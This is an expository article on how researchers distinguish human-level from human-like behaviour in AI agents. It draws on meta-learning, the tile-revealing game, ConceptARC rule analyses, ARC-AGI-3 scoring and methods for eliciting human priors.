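# Measuring How Human-Like an Artificial Agent's Behaviour Is

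## Agents, task distributions and inductive bias

An artificial agent is a computer program that observes its situation, takes actions and learns through training to choose actions that earn more reward. Researchers often judge agents by comparing their scores with people's on the same tasks. An agent that scores as well as people on a task is human-level on that task. Whether it is human-like depends on the pattern of behaviour behind the score, including what is easy or hard for the agent, which errors it makes, and how its choices change with experience. An agent can be human-level without being human-like, because two players with equal scores may be following different rules.

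Computers have worked out the shortest solution to the Rubik's cube from every starting position, and it never takes more than 20 moves. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, points out that these solutions are stored in a huge lookup table and have little structure. The fastest human solvers need around 50 moves. They memorise between a few dozen and a few hundred sequences of turns and work through intermediate goals, such as finishing one side first. An observer who recorded only whether the cube was solved would give the computer and the human the same perfect score.

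With the cube, a researcher can tell the two ways of playing apart by counting moves. Many tasks offer no such clue, so the researcher has to design tests on which the two ways produce different results. Describing these tests requires some vocabulary from machine learning.

### Policies, task distributions and meta-learning

An agent's policy is a rule that gives the probability of each available action in every situation the agent might meet. It may not be possible to put this rule into words.

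A task distribution is a family of tasks together with the probability of drawing each one. Researchers usually train an agent on some tasks from the distribution and keep others for a held-out test. The agent cannot do well on this test just by memorising the answers to the training tasks.

Meta-learning trains a network on many related tasks so that it learns new tasks of the same family quickly, whereas ordinary training prepares it for a single task. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) describes the process as two loops. In the inner loop, a learner works on one task. In the outer loop, a training procedure changes some aspect of the learner so that it does better in the inner loop across the whole series of tasks.

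What the outer loop alters depends on the method. One popular algorithm, Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning (MAML), alters a neural network's initial weights, meaning the connection strengths it has before it sees anything of a new task. Griffiths writes the quantity that MAML minimises as

L(θ) = Σₜ Lₜ(φₜ), where φₜ = θ − α∇Lₜ(θ).

Here θ stands for the initial weights, Lₜ for the error on task t, α for the size of a training step, and φₜ for the weights after one step of training on task t. MAML searches for initial weights from which one step of training leaves as little total error as possible.

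Other meta-learners use a recurrent network, which carries information from one moment to the next in its internal activity. Once the outer loop has finished, the network can adapt to a new task without changing its weights, by using the information it carries forward, including its last action and the reward that followed.

### Inductive bias

Meta-learning changes a learner's inductive bias, which is whatever makes the learner prefer one generalisation over another that fits the data equally well. The idea goes back to 1980, when the computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the observed instances (quoted in Gordon and Desjardins). Tenenbaum and McCoy (2026), in *Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks*, illustrate it with a well-known puzzle about word meaning.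 When someone points to a rabbit and says "gavagai", the word could mean the rabbit, its ear or one of its whiskers. Human learners favour the whole animal, and this preference is an inductive bias because nothing in the scene rules out the other meanings.

Every learner needs an inductive bias. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) bases its method on the no-free-lunch theorem, which states, loosely, that no learning algorithm beats another on average if any function could have generated the data. A learner that generalises well on some tasks must therefore generalise badly on others, so the choice of tasks matters a great deal when comparing people with machines.

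Bayesian inference puts numbers on the idea. Before seeing any data, a learner gives each hypothesis h a prior probability, p(h). The likelihood, p(d | h), is the probability of the data d if h is true. Bayes' theorem combines them into the posterior, the probability of h after the data have come in:

p(h | d) ∝ p(d | h) × p(h).

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The learner multiplies likelihood by prior for every hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. If two learners agree on the likelihoods and see the same data, any difference between their conclusions must come from their priors, so in this framework the prior is the inductive bias.

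Binz and colleagues use the example of a biologist who has found three insects of a new species, 16, 12 and 15 cm long. Individuals vary around their species' mean length with a standard deviation of 2 cm, and the mean lengths of insect species vary around 10 cm with a standard deviation of 3 cm. The three specimens average 14.3 cm, but Bayes' theorem puts the best estimate of the species' mean at about 13.8 cm, because the prior pulls it towards 10. The prior has the most influence when data are scarce, and with thirty specimens of the same average length it would shift the estimate by less than a millimetre.

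The same thing happens when a player must choose an action. In an invented example, a row has three covered tiles, exactly two of which are red. The game uncovers one of the red tiles at random, and the player then decides where to look for the other. Ana expects red tiles to touch, while Ben expects the row to be symmetrical. The game uncovers the left tile.

| Red tiles | Likelihood of seeing left first | Ana's prior | Ana's posterior | Ben's prior | Ben's posterior |
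|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left and middle | 1/2 | 0.4 | 2/3 | 0.1 | 1/9 |
| Middle and right | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Left and right | 1/2 | 0.2 | 1/3 | 0.8 | 8/9 |

For both players, the data rule out one of the three boards but don't distinguish between the other two. Ana uncovers the middle tile next, and Ben uncovers the right one.

Ana and Ben now play many rounds that all start with a red tile on the left, without revising their priors between rounds. If the second red is in the middle half the time and on the right half the time, each averages half a wrong tile per round. If the second red is in the middle nine times out of ten, Ana's average falls to 0.1 and Ben's rises to 0.9. Neither has changed policy, but the difference between their policies affects their scores only under the second task distribution.

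Meta-learning can build a prior of this kind into a neural network. McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, began with a Bayesian model whose prior favours simple formal languages (sets of strings defined by a rule, such as AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on). They sampled languages from that prior, meta-trained a network on them with MAML, and tested it on 56 languages held out of training. A standard network with the same architecture needed about ten times as many examples as a Bayesian learner to reach the same level of performance. The meta-trained network came close to the Bayesian learner's efficiency.

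There is also a theoretical reason to expect this. Binz and colleagues draw on a 1975 theorem showing that, averaged over tasks drawn from the prior, no predictions score better than those of Bayesian inference. The score is the logarithm of the probability that the learner gave to what actually happened. Training a recurrent network to predict well across a task distribution therefore pushes it towards Bayesian inference with that distribution as its prior. Binz and colleagues know of no theorem that guarantees training will reach Bayesian inference, but in practice networks often come close.

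### The tile-revealing task

In *Meta-Learning of Structured Task Distributions in Humans and Machines*, Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues (2020) turned these ideas into a game that both people and agents can play. The player sees a 7 × 7 grid of white tiles with a single red tile showing. Clicking a white tile turns it red or blue. The game ends when the player has found every red tile, and the aim is to uncover as few blue tiles as possible.

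In *Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning*, Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) count each board as one task, because a hidden pattern fixes the colour of every tile in advance, and with it the reward for every click. A task distribution is a collection of boards with a probability for each, and it is structured when a simple rule generates the boards. One rule in the 2023 paper produces rectangles by picking two opposite corners at random, as Kumar and colleagues (2022) explain in the preprint. Only 784 of the 2⁴⁹ (about 560 trillion) possible patterns on a 7 × 7 grid are rectangles, so a player who expects rectangles can rule out nearly every pattern before the first click.

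The agent's policy in this game is a set of 49 probabilities, one for each tile, which change as the board fills in. During training the agent receives these rewards:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Uncovering a red tile | +1 |
| Uncovering a blue tile | −1 |
| Uncovering the last red tile | +10 |
| Choosing a tile that is already uncovered | −2 |

In the 2020 experiments, Kumar and colleagues also discounted future reward by a factor of 0.9 per step. A bonus of 10 that is ten clicks away counts as only about 3.5, so each wasted click reduces the agent's total discounted reward by more than the immediate penalty. In *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases* (2022), Kumar, Correa and colleagues used a smaller version with a 4 × 4 grid, in which the wrong tiles are white instead of blue and the last red tile earns +5.

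Kumar and colleagues use rewards to train the agent, but compare agents with people by counting wrong tiles. Raw counts are difficult to compare across boards because some boards are harder than others. Three wrong tiles may be a good result on a scattered pattern but a poor one on a compact block. To correct for this, the researchers use a simple artificial player called the nearest-neighbour heuristic. It randomly picks a red tile that is already showing, then uncovers one of that tile's covered neighbours at random. It relies only on the tendency of red tiles to be next to each other.

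The researchers run the heuristic 1,000 times on each board and record the mean m and the standard deviation s of its wrong tiles. A person or agent who uncovers x wrong tiles on that board then receives the z-score

z = (x − m) / s.

A lower score is better. Zero means the player matched the heuristic's average, and −1 means the player did one standard deviation better. In a hypothetical example, if the heuristic averages 8 wrong tiles on a board, with a standard deviation of 2.5, a player who uncovers 3 wrong tiles scores (3 − 8) / 2.5 = −2. On an easier board, where the heuristic averages 3 with a standard deviation of 1, the same 3 wrong tiles give a score of 0.

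The correction is not perfect. On a board where the heuristic makes almost the same number of errors every time, s is small, so a single extra mistake changes the score a lot. A z-score also measures only how well someone played, so two players can both reach −2 by different methods, just as Ana and Ben tied on their first set of boards.

### Why a good held-out score does not reveal the rule

Suppose an agent trains on boards generated by one rule, then scores well below zero on new boards from the same rule. It has learned something that carries over to boards it has never seen. Earlier work on structured tasks relied on this kind of evidence, average held-out performance, but Kumar and colleagues argue that it cannot distinguish an agent that has learned the rule from one that has learned statistical patterns the rule produces.

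Suppose the rule is that red tiles form a solid rectangle, and a player has uncovered three of them in an L, filling three corners of a 2 × 2 square. A player who knows the rule is certain that the fourth corner is red, but one who knows only that a tile with two red neighbours is usually red will click on the same tile. They would disagree about a rectangle with a notch cut out of it, but the rule never produces such a board, in training or in the held-out test. Testing on held-out boards guards against memorisation, but a player can still rely on the statistical patterns, because the same rule produced those boards.

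More training would not resolve this either. An agent that reached the Bayesian optimum for its task distribution would play every rule-made board as well as someone who knew the rule. But the training average includes no other boards, so it doesn't constrain how the agent would play them. Real agents also fall short of the optimum, and their design partly determines which imperfect strategy they learn. Kumar and colleagues call this a meta-inductive bias, meaning that the meta-learning system tends to acquire some strategies over others, whatever its designers intended when they chose the training tasks.

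A model can predict held-out data almost perfectly and still fail to apply the underlying rule to a new task. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on ten million simulated sequences of planets moving around a sun. On held-out sequences its predictions reached an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet and searched for the formula that best described its answers. Across five samples of solar systems they found five different formulas, none of which was Newton's law or made physical sense. A comparison model with direct access to the planets' masses, positions and velocities yielded the correct law every time. The transformer may still hold some trace of Newton's law, but it failed to use the law when the new task required it, and its near-perfect orbit predictions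 had not revealed this failure.

Vafa and colleagues found the gap by changing what the network had to predict. In the tile game, researchers keep the task the same and change the boards. They compare how well people and agents do on boards generated by a rule and on boards from a control distribution, which share measured statistics with the first set but were not generated by the rule. In the 2020 experiments, people did better on the rule-generated boards and agents did better on the controls.

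## Human-level performance and human-like behaviour

Comparing an agent's average score with people's is enough to determine whether it is human-level on a set of tasks. Human-likeness is a matter of degree, because an agent can do poorly on the same tasks as people but make different errors.

In the invented example below, people and four agents attempt four types of puzzle. The numbers are percentages of puzzles solved.

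| | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Type 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90 | 80 | 60 | 50 | 70 |
| Agent A | 88 | 82 | 61 | 49 | 70 |
| Agent B | 50 | 60 | 80 | 90 | 70 |
| Agent C | 98 | 94 | 84 | 80 | 89 |
| Agent D | 60 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 40 |

Agents A and B both match people's overall score. A has the same order of difficulty as people, but B does best on the puzzles that people find hardest. Agents C and D also share people's order of difficulty, although C scores higher than people on every type of puzzle and D scores thirty points lower. A, B and C are therefore human-level, while A, C and D are human-like in which puzzles are hard for them. A teacher could better predict which puzzles a class would find hard from D's results than from B's, even though B scores far higher.

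A researcher would expect Agent A's row from an agent that uses people's method, and B's row from one that does not. But the table records only results, and some other method might happen to produce A's row, while different test conditions might explain B's. An agent that solved every puzzle would have no order of difficulty to compare with people's, so researchers would need a finer measure, such as the number of moves it made.

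### Performance and competence

A test score can also misrepresent ability. Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, what a system does on a given test, from competence, the underlying ability the test should reveal. The linguist Noam Chomsky drew the distinction in 1965, and the cognitive scientist Chaz Firestone applied it to comparisons of people and machines in 2020. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, illustrate it with a student who passes by cheating, without knowing the material, and another who knows the material but fails because of anxiety. To avoid assuming that machines have knowledge, Millière and Rathkopf define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions.

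A researcher can therefore wrongly credit a machine with an ability because it scores well, or wrongly deny it one because it fails. Millière and Rathkopf observe that people who study language models guard almost exclusively against the first error. They describe two biases that lead to the second.

They call one of them auxiliary oversight, the assumption that a failure always shows a lack of the ability being tested. A failure can have other causes. For example, Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank tested whether language models are sensitive to grammar. They asked models directly which sentence was better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", and also compared the probabilities the models assigned to the two sentences. The probabilities often showed more sensitivity to grammar than the answers did. Answering the question also requires the ability to judge sentences explicitly,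 which a model can lack even if it tracks grammar.

Too little computation can also hide an ability. One experimental model was told that someone had bought larger jars for a glow-stick lamp, and had to decide whether the glow sticks or the jars had been too big. It favoured the jars after a few internal processing steps, but correctly favoured the glow sticks after more steps. Another network had already formed a general method for modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces), but it did poorly on new sums until further training removed memorised answers that interfered with the method.

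The other bias is mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that a machine lacks real competence if it succeeds by a process people don't use. Millière and Rathkopf reply with the example of addition. A program that looks up memorised sums is not competent, because it cannot handle a sum outside its table, but a network that has learned a general algorithm is, even if no person adds that way. On this view, a difference from people counts against a machine's competence only if it narrows the machine's ability.

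### The rules behind correct answers in ConceptARC

The argument about competence becomes harder when the ability being tested is supposed to be human-like. François Chollet introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019 to measure a human-like form of intelligence. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a transformation, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet based the tasks on ideas he considered close to innate in people, such as objects, number and simple geometry. Researchers normally report only how many grids a model gets right.

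Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, also examined the rules that models gave for their answers. They used ConceptARC, a simpler puzzle set from 2023 that covers 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". Each concept has ten puzzles with three test grids each, for a total of 480 tasks.

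The team tested three reasoning models, which generate intermediate reasoning before they answer: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The models received each task either as text, with a digit from 0 to 9 for each colour, or as images. In some runs they could write and run Python code. They had one attempt at each task and had to return the finished grid and a rule in words. The human results came from participants in the 2023 study, who saw images and drew their answers in an editor. The table gives the percentage of correct grids, with the models at medium reasoning effort.

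| | Text | Text with Python | Images | Images with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1 | 75.6 | 5.6 | 29.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 60.4 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2 | 55.0 | 5.2 | 6.9 |
| People | – | – | 73.0 | – |

The o3 model performed at human level on text. Claude Sonnet 4 seemed to fall well short of people, mostly because it formatted its answers incorrectly. When Beger and colleagues accepted correct grids in the wrong format, Claude's score on text without Python rose from 60.2% to 72.5%.

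Beger and colleagues found no significant correlation between how difficult concepts were for models and how difficult they were for people. Working from text with Python, o3 solved 80% of the counting tasks, against 61% for people, but only 47% of the tasks that involved cleaning up a noisy picture, against 89% for people. The researchers link this to the size of the answer, since a counting task often needs only a single row or column, whereas a clean-up task requires reproducing nearly the whole grid.

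The team then classified the rules by hand, using the designers' rules as a reference. An intended rule fits the demonstrations and uses the concept the designers had in mind. An unintended rule also fits them but relies on something else, and an incorrect rule does not fit them. On a task where the solver should remove the top and bottom objects, Claude's rule was intended. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the digit that encodes their colour, and remove the first two. This fits every demonstration but does not use the designers' concept, so it counts as unintended. The rule from o3 was to delete all the smallest objects, which does not fit the demonstrations, so it counts as incorrect.

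The next table shows the rules that accompanied correct grids, as percentages. The models worked from text with Python.

| | Intended | Unintended | Incorrect | Not classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.7 | 20.9 | 6.3 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4 | 19.7 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 1.1 |
| People | 74.0 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 18.8 |

About 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's. The size of this difference depends on the human rules that the team could not classify because they were missing or unclear. Excluding these raises the share of people's correct grids with an intended rule to 91.1%. On the extreme assumption that all of them were unintended or incorrect, the human figure would be 26%, and the difference from o3 would almost disappear. The 2023 study also collected no rules from people whose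 grids were wrong. The classification was fairly reliable, since four annotators who independently judged the same 192 rules agreed in 85% of cases on average.

When tasks were presented as images, scores underestimated the models' abilities. The o3 model gave the intended rule on 40.0% of tasks, but only 29.2% of its grids were correct. For Gemini, the figures were 23.5% and 5.8%. The models often misjudged the size of a grid or the position of an object, so they could identify the right rule and still produce the wrong grid.

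### Does a stated rule show the rule used?

A model might find its answer in one way and describe it in another, so Beger and colleagues checked whether each grid matched the rule the model gave with it. When the tasks were presented as text, they matched in 98% of o3's answers, 95% of Gemini's and 92% of Claude's. A match is better evidence that the model used its stated rule when the grid is wrong. A correct grid also fits the intended rule, so we can't tell which rule the model used. But when an odd rule predicts a particular wrong grid and the model produces exactly that grid, the match is hard to explain unless the rule played a part.

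A model can also state different rules on different attempts at the same task, so a single stated rule doesn't describe the model in general. Beger and colleagues ran each model three times on 48 of the tasks. The overall share of each kind of rule stayed stable, but a model's rule fell into the same category all three times on only 54% to 56% of the tasks.

Researchers can test for unintended rules without relying on the rules a model states, by changing a feature that only the unintended rules use. Beger and colleagues did this in a preliminary test of a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.2, on tasks from the original ARC. They replaced the ten digits that represent colours with symbols such as "!" and "?". The intended rules still work with these symbols, but a rule that sorts colours by number does not. In two runs, accuracy fell from 77.2% and 80.8% to 63.2% and 67.1%. The researchers conclude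 that the model had adapted too closely to the usual digits. The drop does not prove that GPT-5.2 used numerical rules, because grids of unfamiliar symbols may simply be harder for it to read. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports a related sign of familiarity with ARC in Gemini 3 Deep Think, which matched digits to ARC's own colours while solving tasks, such as 3 to green, although the prompt did not contain the colour code.

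### Is an unintended rule a fault?

The demonstrations in a ConceptARC task never rule out every alternative rule, so human inductive biases determine which one seems natural. Beger and colleagues describe the unintended rules as a mismatch with human abstractions rather than as wrong, and they acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people would take the same shortcuts if they had to work from digits.

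An unintended rule always counts against human-likeness, but by Millière and Rathkopf's standard, whether it counts against competence depends on how well it generalises. In one task, which required finding the bottom shape in a stack of overlapping shapes, Claude's rule was to choose the colour that filled the smallest fraction of its bounding box (the smallest rectangle that encloses it). This works on all the demonstrations and every test grid, because a shape with others on top of it shows less of its area. It would fail on a similar stack whose bottom shape was mostly visible.

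In the published results, unintended rules led to wrong grids more often than intended rules did. When o3 gave an intended rule on text with Python, its grid was correct about 96% of the time. When it gave an unintended rule, the grid was correct only about 55% of the time, even though the rule fitted all the demonstrations. The figures were 95% and 54% for Gemini, and 77% and 36% for Claude. Since o3's grids nearly always matched its rules, most of its failures with unintended rules came from the rule itself, not from misapplying it. The unintended rules were therefore narrower as a group, which is a fault whether or not one cares if a machine thinks like a person, though some of them may still be general.

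More test grids per task make narrow rules easier to detect. A rule that gives the right answer half the time by luck has a one-in-two chance of passing one test grid, but only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing ten. In a November 2026 follow-up, *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, including Beger and Yi, built 1,600 new tasks on the same 16 concepts, each with three demonstrations and ten test grids. They tested newer models whose weights are public. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5% of the test grids. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the tasks but all ten in only 23%.

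Three demonstrations may be too few for these models to infer the rule. When Mondorf and colleagues trained a small network from scratch on the three demonstrations for each task, it solved 17.6% of the test grids. With 24 demonstrations per task, it solved 77.4%.

Mondorf and colleagues also examined how the models represent tasks internally. They took two tasks that shared a label and a third with a different label, and measured how often the model's internal activity placed the matching pair closer together, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. In the layer of Qwen3.5-27B where the effect was strongest, this happened 73% of the time when the labels were the operations that tasks require, such as recolouring or moving an object, and 65% of the time when they were ConceptARC concepts. The model had therefore formed abstractions that hold across many different tasks, but these followed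 the operations more closely than the designers' concepts. The researchers do not know whether the model relies on this organisation to solve tasks.

The follow-up compares models with one another, not with people, so it cannot show whether newer models have become more human-like. It also leaves out the strongest models. GPT-6.2, which OpenAI released in November 2026, scores 98.5% on the original ARC according to ARC Prize's *Results*, but that score measures how many grids are correct, not which rules produced them.

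### A measure of human-level efficiency

ARC-AGI-3, the third test in the ARC series, compares models with people on small turn-based games played on a 64 × 64 grid. The player receives no instructions and has to discover both the controls and the goal. Each game has several levels, and the score depends on how many actions the player needs to complete each one. Only moves in the game count, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves without losing points.

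The ARC Prize Foundation calls its measure Relative Human Action Efficiency. Ten people play each game for the first time. For each level, the researchers rank those who finish by their number of actions and take the middle person, or the slower of the two in the middle, as the human baseline h. An agent that completes the level in a actions scores

S = (h / a)².

An agent that is faster than the baseline can earn more than 100% on a level, up to 115%. A level that the agent does not complete scores zero. The score for a game is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number, and it cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed. The final score is the average over all games.

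Suppose an agent plays a game with five levels and completes the first four:

| Level (and weight) | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 12 | 24 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 20 | 25 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 50 | not completed | 0 |

The weighted sum is 1 × 1.00 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.64 + 4 × 0.25 = 4.42. Dividing by the total weight of 15 gives a score of about 29%. Because of the squaring, an agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline earns only a quarter of the credit.

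When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. By November, ARC Prize listed 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 99.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, a version of the OpenAI model, reached its score with a provider adapter, software that preserves a model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that this earlier model scored 54.8% when it could carry forward only its own written notes and 99.9% with the adapter, at the same reasoning effort. Anyone who saw only the lower score might have underestimated the model's competence, a mistake that Millière and Rathkopf call auxiliary oversight.

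These scores show human-level efficiency, but they don't measure how human-like the behaviour is. The formula uses only the number of actions, so two players who take different routes of the same length get the same score. Using fewer actions than people also raises the score, whereas a measure of likeness would count this as a difference from human behaviour. With the adapter and at its highest effort setting, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

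Judging whether models play like people would require comparing their moves. Researchers could check which levels take people and models the most extra actions, or which parts of a game they explore first. ARC Prize has released 342 step-by-step recordings of people playing the 25 public games, as it describes in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) adds recordings of people thinking aloud as they play, for comparison with language models. However, according to *Explore Before You Solve* (2026), simple strategies without intelligent exploration can solve all 25 public games, so a win on one of them reveals little about how the player found the solution.

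## Finding tasks that suit human expectations

Comparing structured and control boards can show how human-like an agent is only if people do better on the structured ones. If people did equally well on both, an agent that did the same might play as they do, or the researchers might have chosen a rule that means nothing to people. Researchers therefore need tasks that fit human inductive biases, and evidence that people do well on them. They can write down a rule that people seem to favour, sample people's expectations directly, or start with a task people do well and remove what their knowledge relies on.

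### Writing down a rule

The rectangles in the tile game are one such rule. Function learning, in which people see part of a curve and predict the rest, tests a researcher's guess more thoroughly. In *Probing the Compositionality of Intuitive Functions*, Schulz, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2016) proposed that people understand complicated curves as combinations of straight lines, repeating waves and smooth bends.

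They expressed this with Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over curves. Each has a kernel, a formula for how closely the curve's heights at two points x and x′ vary together. The kernel for smooth bends is

k(x, x′) = θ² exp(−(x − x′)² / 2l²).

Here θ sets the size of the bends and l sets how far apart two points can be before their heights become unrelated. Adding or multiplying two kernels gives another kernel. For example, adding the kernels for a line and a wave gives a wave that follows a slope. The compositional curves in the study combined up to three different kernels. For comparison, the researchers used a spectral mixture, whose kernel is a weighted sum of fading cosine waves. It can approximate the same patterns but has no separate part for a line or a repeating wave.

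In the first experiment, 52 people saw 20 compositional curves and chose between three continuations of each. They chose the compositional one 69% of the time, the spectral one 17% and the smooth one 14%. Because the curves were compositional, people may have simply recognised the correct continuation. The follow-up is more revealing because its curves came from the spectral mixture. In it, 65 people chose between a spectral and a compositional continuation, and they still preferred the compositional one 68% of the time.

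Another experiment came close to comparing structured and control distributions. Fifty people saw 20 compositional and 20 spectral curves that were similar on several statistical measures, including how evenly their variation was spread across fast and slow waves. People judged that they could predict the compositional curves better, but nobody scored their predictions.

A written rule also limits what researchers can discover, because people can only show a preference for patterns that someone thought to include. Schulz and colleagues think their own set of building blocks is probably too simple.

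### Sampling expectations with a chain of people

A 4 × 4 board of red and white tiles has 65,536 possible patterns, too many for anyone to say how strongly they expect each one. *Gibbs Sampling with People* (Harrison, Adolfi and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to recover this kind of distribution of expectations from many small judgements. Gibbs sampling is a standard computer method that samples from a complicated distribution by changing one component at a time while the others stay fixed. In the human version, participants make the changes. In one experiment, one participant used a slider to adjust the hue, saturation or lightness of a colour until it best matched a word such as "lavender", and the next participant adjusted another of the three.

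Kumar and colleagues adapted the method to 4 × 4 boards in 2022:

1. The computer starts with a random board and hides one tile.
2. A participant sees the other 15 tiles and chooses the colour the hidden one should have "such that the board is generated by a very simple rule".
3. The computer fills in that colour, hides a different tile and passes the board to a new participant.
4. Once people have chosen a colour for all 16 tiles, the board counts as one sample, and the next sweep starts from it.

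The team ran 100 chains of 15 sweeps with 272 people, which makes 24,000 choices. They kept the 500 most frequent boards.

A made-up two-tile board shows why the method works. Suppose everyone gives a probability of 0.4 to two red tiles, 0.4 to two white tiles and 0.1 to each of the mixed boards. If the left tile is red, the hidden right tile is red with probability 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8. If participants choose red 80% of the time in this case, and follow the corresponding probabilities in the others, the chain will eventually spend 40% of its time on each matching board and 10% on each mixed one. These are the probabilities everyone started with, so the method recovers them without anyone having to state them.

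This depends on people choosing each colour as often as they expect it. If they always chose the likelier colour, the chain would reach a matching board and stay there forever. Harrison and colleagues relax the assumption by supposing that each option i has a value ℓᵢ for the participant, to which random noise is added, and that the participant picks the highest total. For a common type of noise, the probability of choosing option i is

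p(i) = exp(γℓᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(γℓⱼ),

where γ is larger when there is less noise. If the values are the logarithms of the prior probabilities, the chain settles on the prior raised to the power γ and rescaled to sum to one. With γ = 1 this is the prior itself. With γ = 2, the probability of two red tiles in the example rises from 0.40 to 0.47. The method can therefore exaggerate or flatten people's expectations, but it keeps the boards in the right order.

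The chain must also be able to reach any board from any other, and it must run long enough that the starting board doesn't matter. Finally, the participants must share a prior. If they don't, the result is a mixture of priors that may not describe any of them, and a group from another culture might produce a different mixture.

The ranking of the 500 boards selected in the 4 × 4 study must be rough, because the chains produced 1,500 samples at one board per sweep, so each selected board appeared at most three times on average. The instructions also asked for a very simple rule, so the boards reflect what people expect of a rule-made pattern, which may differ from what they expect of patterns in general. The tile game is a separate check, because players look for red tiles instead of judging simplicity. Fifty people played it and did better on the elicited boards than on a matched control.

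### Passing boards on from memory

Researchers can also use a language model instead of human participants. *Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2024) describes Gibbs sampling with OpenAI's GPT-4. The model receives an object's name and a colour code with one number missing, and fills in the number.

*Comparing Abstraction in Humans and Large Language Models Using Multimodal Serial Reproduction* (Kumar, Marjieh and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 with 348 people using a method like the game of telephone. A person studied a 7 × 7 board for five seconds and reproduced it from memory, and the result became the next person's board. Memory is imperfect, so people fill the gaps with what they expect. If they all share a prior and do this by Bayesian inference, the patterns they infer eventually follow that prior, whatever the first board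 was.

In a second set of chains, one person described the board in words and the next drew a board from the description. If people have the same expectations when they see a board as when they read about one, adding the description should not change the kinds of boards the chains end with. The researchers ran 100 chains of each type, with ten boards per chain, for people and for GPT-4.

Passing boards through language made them simpler on all three measures of complexity, and the effect was larger for people than for GPT-4. In the language chains, people most often produced patterns with easy names, such as stripes and squares, while their most frequent boards in the picture-only chains were harder to describe. GPT-4's boards were easy to describe in both kinds of chain. The researchers conclude that GPT-4's visual representations are closer to language than people's.

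The difference might also come from the procedure. In the picture-only chains, people reproduced a board from memory, whereas GPT-4 could still access the image while copying it as a grid of ones and zeros. GPT-4's picture-only chain therefore already involved text, which could explain why adding descriptions had less effect. GPT-4 also altered more tiles per step than people did, even though it had nothing to memorise. Some of those changes may be errors in reading the image rather than evidence of its expectations.

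### Removing what knowledge relies on

Testing chess players' memory was an early way to separate knowledge from general ability. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) showed positions to a master, a strong amateur and a beginner for five seconds, then asked them to rebuild each position from memory. In middle-game positions from real games, with 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the pieces from real positions were scattered at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had on real positions.

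With only three players, and two random middle-game positions each, the study could easily have missed a small advantage. In *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, Sala and Gobet (2016) combined 28 samples, totalling 903 people, from fields such as chess, music and programming. Expertise correlated at 0.41 with recall of random material, or 0.29 after correcting for unpublished weak results. Their explanation is that a few familiar groups of pieces still occur by chance on a scrambled board, and experts know more of these groups. Scrambling therefore removes most, but not all, of what an expert's knowledge relies on.

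Video games let researchers block players' use of different kinds of prior knowledge, one at a time. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) built a game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and enemies, and takes a key to a door. They then made versions that changed how the game looked or how the controls worked, but kept the layout, the reward and the shortest route the same. A different group of 120 people played each version, without being told the goal.

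| Version of the game | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual key sequence | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects are plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects have misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| As with the disguised empty space, but no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
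| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All visual knowledge about objects removed | 20 | 40 |

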